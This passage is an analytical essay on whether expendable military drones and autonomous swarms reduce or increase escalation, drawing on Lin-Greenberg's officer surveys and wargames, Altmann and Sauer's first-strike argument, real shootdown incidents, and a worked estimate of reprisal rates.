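Lin-Greenberg also ran surveys, which allowed more variation. In the doctoral thesis *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Lin-Greenberg asked 78 US officers how they would respond if a rival shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2, and the fate of the U-2's pilot varied. Officers chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site.

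| What the rival shot down | Chose a show of force or an airstrike | Chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37 percent | 21 percent |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53 percent | 32 percent |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68 percent | 26 percent |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81 percent | 57 percent |

Each row covers only about 20 officers, so small differences mean little. A later survey of 158 officers, reported with the wargames, found the same overall pattern. Officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived. They may have been reacting to the rival's willingness to risk killing someone.

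Members of the US public also favoured restraint after the loss of a drone. In a survey of 1,609 people, 16 to 24 percent wanted a show of force or an airstrike after a rival shot down a drone, compared with 46 to 48 percent when a pilot died. The percentages varied with the rival's strength.

Still, about a fifth of the officers would have bombed the missile site over the loss of a drone, so the political buffer makes escalation less likely but does not rule it out. Lin-Greenberg expects the buffer to weaken if repeated losses start to limit what a force can do, which would happen sooner to a country with a small fleet.

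The participants were American and mostly military, and no opposing team responded to their moves. Elected leaders may weigh public opinion more heavily than these participants did. Lin-Greenberg also notes that people may take more risks in a game than in a real crisis, because nothing is at stake.

### Readier to launch, and readier to shoot

The thesis also tested decisions made before a loss, and the same 78 officers were less careful with drones. They considered an attack on a rival's chemical weapons plant. The attack had a moderate chance of success, and there was a 50 percent chance that the rival would attack the US force. Sixty-three percent would have launched the mission with a drone, 31 percent with a crewed bomber and 8 percent with ground troops.

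The public did not share this preference. Among 303 people, support for the mission was 57 percent with a drone, 52 percent with a bomber and 61 percent with ground troops, and the differences were not statistically significant. In another public survey, the chance of success affected approval far more than the type of force did. Crewless aircraft may therefore remove a reason for hesitation that matters more to officers than to the public.

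Officers were also more willing to shoot at someone else's drone than at a crewed aircraft. In another scenario, an armed aircraft approached a coalition base and ignored radio calls. Fifty-one percent would have gone as far as shooting it down if it was a drone, compared with 10 percent if it had a pilot on board. They were also more likely to cite hostile intent or the need for defence when the intruder was a drone, even though it behaved identically to the crewed aircraft.

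The wargame teams reasoned in a similar way about an intruding aircraft. Those facing a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or unable to use the radio, and planned to escort the jet before escalating. Teams facing a drone tended to skip steps, partly because, as a fighter pilot pointed out, warning shots are of little use when nobody is aboard to see them.

This matters for drone swarms because a drone with a fault can look hostile. If its software has crashed, it might not follow an escort or rock its wings, as a pilot with a broken radio can, and people are less inclined to look for an innocent explanation.

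### From one Predator to an armed swarm

The experiments compare aircraft with and without a crew, but they do not test whether cheapness matters. The Predator was not especially cheap, at just over $4 million. A hundred drones at $20,000 each would cost $2 million, about half as much. On price alone, a government might accept losing the whole swarm more easily than losing one Predator. But if the swarm were the only thing guarding a ship, losing it could create pressure to respond immediately.

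The aircraft in the shootdown games was also unarmed, whereas an armed swarm can kill people. Lin-Greenberg's results concern how a country responds to losing a drone, so they give no reason to expect restraint from a country whose soldiers a swarm has just killed, however cheap the swarm was.

Autonomy also makes the results harder to apply. Lin-Greenberg's teams could argue for half an hour, and one team used that time to abandon a planned strike. Two swarms that are allowed to return fire could exhaust their ammunition before people could discuss what to do. The political buffer would not slow the software, though it would still help afterwards, when governments decide whether to continue.

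Autonomy also makes responsibility uncertain. A government attacked by an autonomous drone might treat the attack as a malfunction, which would let both sides back down, or it might suspect the attacker of using the machine as an excuse. Lin-Greenberg treats greater autonomy as an open question, asking "What does it look like when more drones are more autonomous?" in Dizikes's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025).

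### The case for striking first

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous swarms would encourage deliberate attacks, apart from any risk of an accidental clash. In their view, swarms lower the political risk of an attack, especially in a democracy, by keeping soldiers out of danger. The machines are also cheap enough to be disposable, and a swarm is hard to stop because many can arrive at once from different directions.

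They concede that none of the three would by itself radically change military decisions, and that a cheap weapon is not necessarily more likely to be used. The incentive to attack first comes from combining the three. Suppose a base can shoot down 30 drones in one attack. An attacker who sends 30 gains nothing, however cheap they are, but one who sends 100 gets 70 through. If those 70 can destroy the defender's own drones on the ground, waiting becomes dangerous for both sides.

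This argument is compatible with the wargame results. Lin-Greenberg's teams had to decide whether a past loss was worth fighting over, while Altmann and Sauer consider a government that thinks it can gain something by starting a fight. The same leader could choose not to respond to the loss of one drone and later order a surprise attack with a thousand.

The argument that this incentive leads to an attack is weaker. A first strike helps only if the attacker can find the other side's drones, and small drones are easy to hide and spread out. If the defender keeps 500 of its 1,000 drones in scattered trucks, the attacker has to expect a reply from at least those 500. A large force of cheap drones can therefore also give a side reason to wait, provided that the force can survive the opening attack. Altmann and Sauer's argument is stronger where the targets are few and hard to replace, such as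 radar antennas or command posts.

They cite a wargame described in CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* to support their claim that uncrewed systems lower the hurdles to using force. The game was designed to explore how countries and groups might use drones and how others would respond, which is a good way to generate scenarios. Lin-Greenberg's survey on the chemical weapons plant is stronger evidence for the claim, because it gave officers the same mission but randomly assigned the forces involved.

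### What happened after real losses

Real cases mostly fit the idea of restraint after a loss, but each has other explanations. The table includes one crewed aircraft for comparison.

| Event | Reply | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone, October 2015 | None that outsiders observed | Moscow denied losing an aircraft |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | Airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, and sanctions | Russia already had forces fighting in Syria |
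| Pakistan shoots down an Iranian drone, June 2017 | None, and no public comment | The drone was deep inside Pakistani airspace |
| Iran shoots down a US Global Hawk, June 2019 | A cyberattack | Washington feared a wider war |
| A Russian fighter destroys a US Reaper, March 2023 | Protests, but no strike | Both countries have nuclear weapons |
| Iran shoots down US Reapers, 2026 | Impossible to separate from other US strikes | The two countries were already fighting |

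The two Turkish shootdowns are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because they involved the same two countries and happened only a month apart. Even so, one killed a pilot in public view, while the other left Moscow free to deny involvement. Deniability may be part of how drones reduce tension, but it also hides cases from researchers, because a government that ignores a lost drone may never announce the loss.

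The 2019 shootdown is a better test of whether the absence of a crew matters. Tension between Washington and Tehran was already high, and The World (2022) judges that the incident had many of the ingredients of a broader war. The aircraft cost about $130 million, so it was not financially expendable. President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference".

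By contrast, the losses of 2026 are weak evidence about restraint. ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026) appeared on 8 July, when US forces were already striking Iran. CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* reports further losses of another type, the MQ-1. No one can tell which US strikes, if any, answered a particular shootdown. The losses do suggest how much a government will tolerate when nobody is aboard, since 30 aircraft with two people in each would have put 60 lives at risk.

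Events on NATO's eastern border show more about how readily forces shoot. According to Dizikes, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the Russian drones that entered their airspace in 2025. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not fire, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. The difference matches the officers' answers about an intruder, but it may also reflect the pilots' ability to respond to an interception, which a drone on a fixed course lacks.

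In the early hours of 11 November 2026, NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), officials did not know what type it was. They thought it might have strayed during a Ukrainian attack on Russia, in which case the jets were firing at a friendly country's drone. One missile missed, and its fragments came down in a Lithuanian district. The drone then crossed Latvia and continued towards Estonia, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*.

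The crews first held their fire because the drone was over a built-up area. Polish commanders also let a Russian drone return to Ukraine out of concern for civilians, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace*. There is less reason for restraint when the target has no pilot, but shooting it down can still endanger people on the ground. More frequent shooting also brings more missiles and wreckage down on them.

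### Whether cheap drones get less testing and supervision

A commander who accepts losing a drone may also come to accept a poorly tested one, because testing saves less money when each drone is cheap. Suppose a drone costs $20,000 and crashes once in 100 flights, and a $1 million test programme would halve that rate. The programme would save $100 per flight in lost drones, so it would take 10,000 flights to pay for itself. For a $20 million aircraft with the same crash rate, it would take ten.

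The calculation includes only the cost of the drone, but a falling drone can injure someone whatever its price. A budget office that relies on this calculation will therefore test cheap drones too little, unless someone includes the harm to other people.

It is harder to establish whether officers reason like this. Participants in Lin-Greenberg's games called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset" and suggested using one as "bait" to test an opponent's reactions. They valued the drone less than a crew, but when the same seven teams planned a reconnaissance flight, three also considered how to protect it. One chose a higher altitude and varied flight times, although this would probably mean worse pictures.

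The US rules one might check first do not set a lower standard for cheap machines. Altmann and Sauer quote the Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on whether the weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention, not on its price. But some of the combat aviators Lin-Greenberg interviewed for the 2019 thesis had no guidance on whether to intercept drones and crewed aircraft differently, so they had to judge for themselves how much care an uncrewed aircraft deserved.

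The clearest pressure to reduce supervision comes from rivals. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor did. That concern is about speed, and it would apply to an expensive autonomous jet as much as to a cheap drone.

The US Navy's drone boat trials provide mixed evidence. The Pentagon's delivery deadline may have left less time for checks, but sailors put their concerns about the software in writing. Their report shows that people who work beside cheap machines do not necessarily care less about testing them. It does not support the idea that officers knowingly approve weaker tests because a drone is attritable. Better evidence would be hard to get without the test plans and waivers.

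### Fewer reprisals per incident, more incidents

Lin-Greenberg accepts that both effects operate. In a talk reported by Vercesi (2026) in *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg called them escalation control and moral hazard, and expected conflicts to be more frequent but generally less intense. In his thesis, he argues that more missions create more chances for something to go wrong. A drone might hit a nuclear command post that its operators took for an ordinary headquarters, or a gunner might mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

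The balance depends on three quantities:

military replies = missions × chance of a shootdown × chance that a shootdown brings a military reply

The officers' answers give a figure for each. Suppose a country considers 100 missions near an opponent, both sides think like the surveyed officers, and every attempt to shoot down an aircraft succeeds.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Missions launched out of 100 | 31 | 63 |
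| Aircraft shot down | 3 | 32 |
| Share of shootdowns that bring a military reply | 81 percent | 37 percent |
| Military replies | about 3 | about 12 |

The drones lead to less than half as many military replies per shootdown as crewed aircraft, but more than four times as many in total. Most of the increase comes from the opponent's greater readiness to shoot at drones. Even if the country launched all 100 missions whichever aircraft it used, drones would lead to about 19 replies and crewed aircraft to about eight.

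With these reply rates, drones reduce the total number of replies only if they cause less than about 2.2 times as many shootdowns as crewed aircraft would. This is a break-even point, not a forecast. The three figures come from separate scenarios, involving an attack on a weapons plant, an armed intruder and an unarmed reconnaissance flight, and the crewed column assumes that every shootdown kills the pilot. A real opponent may also shoot less readily than a US officer answering a survey.

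The danger of war depends on how severe the replies are as well as how many there are, because a show of force over a drone may be much less dangerous than an airstrike to avenge a pilot. If each reply in the crewed column had a 2 percent chance of starting a war, the expected number of wars would be about 0.05. If each reply in the drone column had a 0.2 percent chance, the expected number would be about 0.02, even with more than four times as many replies. Drones would then make small clashes more common and wars rarer. That result depends on the 0.2 percent figure, which is invented. At 1 percent, drones would more than double the expected number of wars.

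### What would settle the balance

Lists of shootdowns cannot settle the question, because they leave out uneventful flights and those that commanders cancelled. Researchers would need to know how many crewed and uncrewed missions flew near an opponent, how often that opponent fired, and every reply, including secret and cyber ones. They would also need to know how many drone missions replaced crewed flights, removing the risk of a pilot's death, and how many were extra flights that added chances for a clash.

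Experimenters could adapt Lin-Greenberg's games to swarms by changing one feature at a time: whether teams lose one drone or 100, whether each costs $20,000 or $4 million, and whether a person or software chooses the targets. The most useful version would add a second team and let the swarm kill some of its soldiers. If that team held back as readily as the teams that lost a Predator, the case for expendable drones as a political buffer would be much stronger. To test care before launch, experimenters could offer officers the same mission, with the same known software fault and the same risk to bystanders, and vary only the price of the drone. If more officers launched the cheap drone, the low price would be making them less careful.
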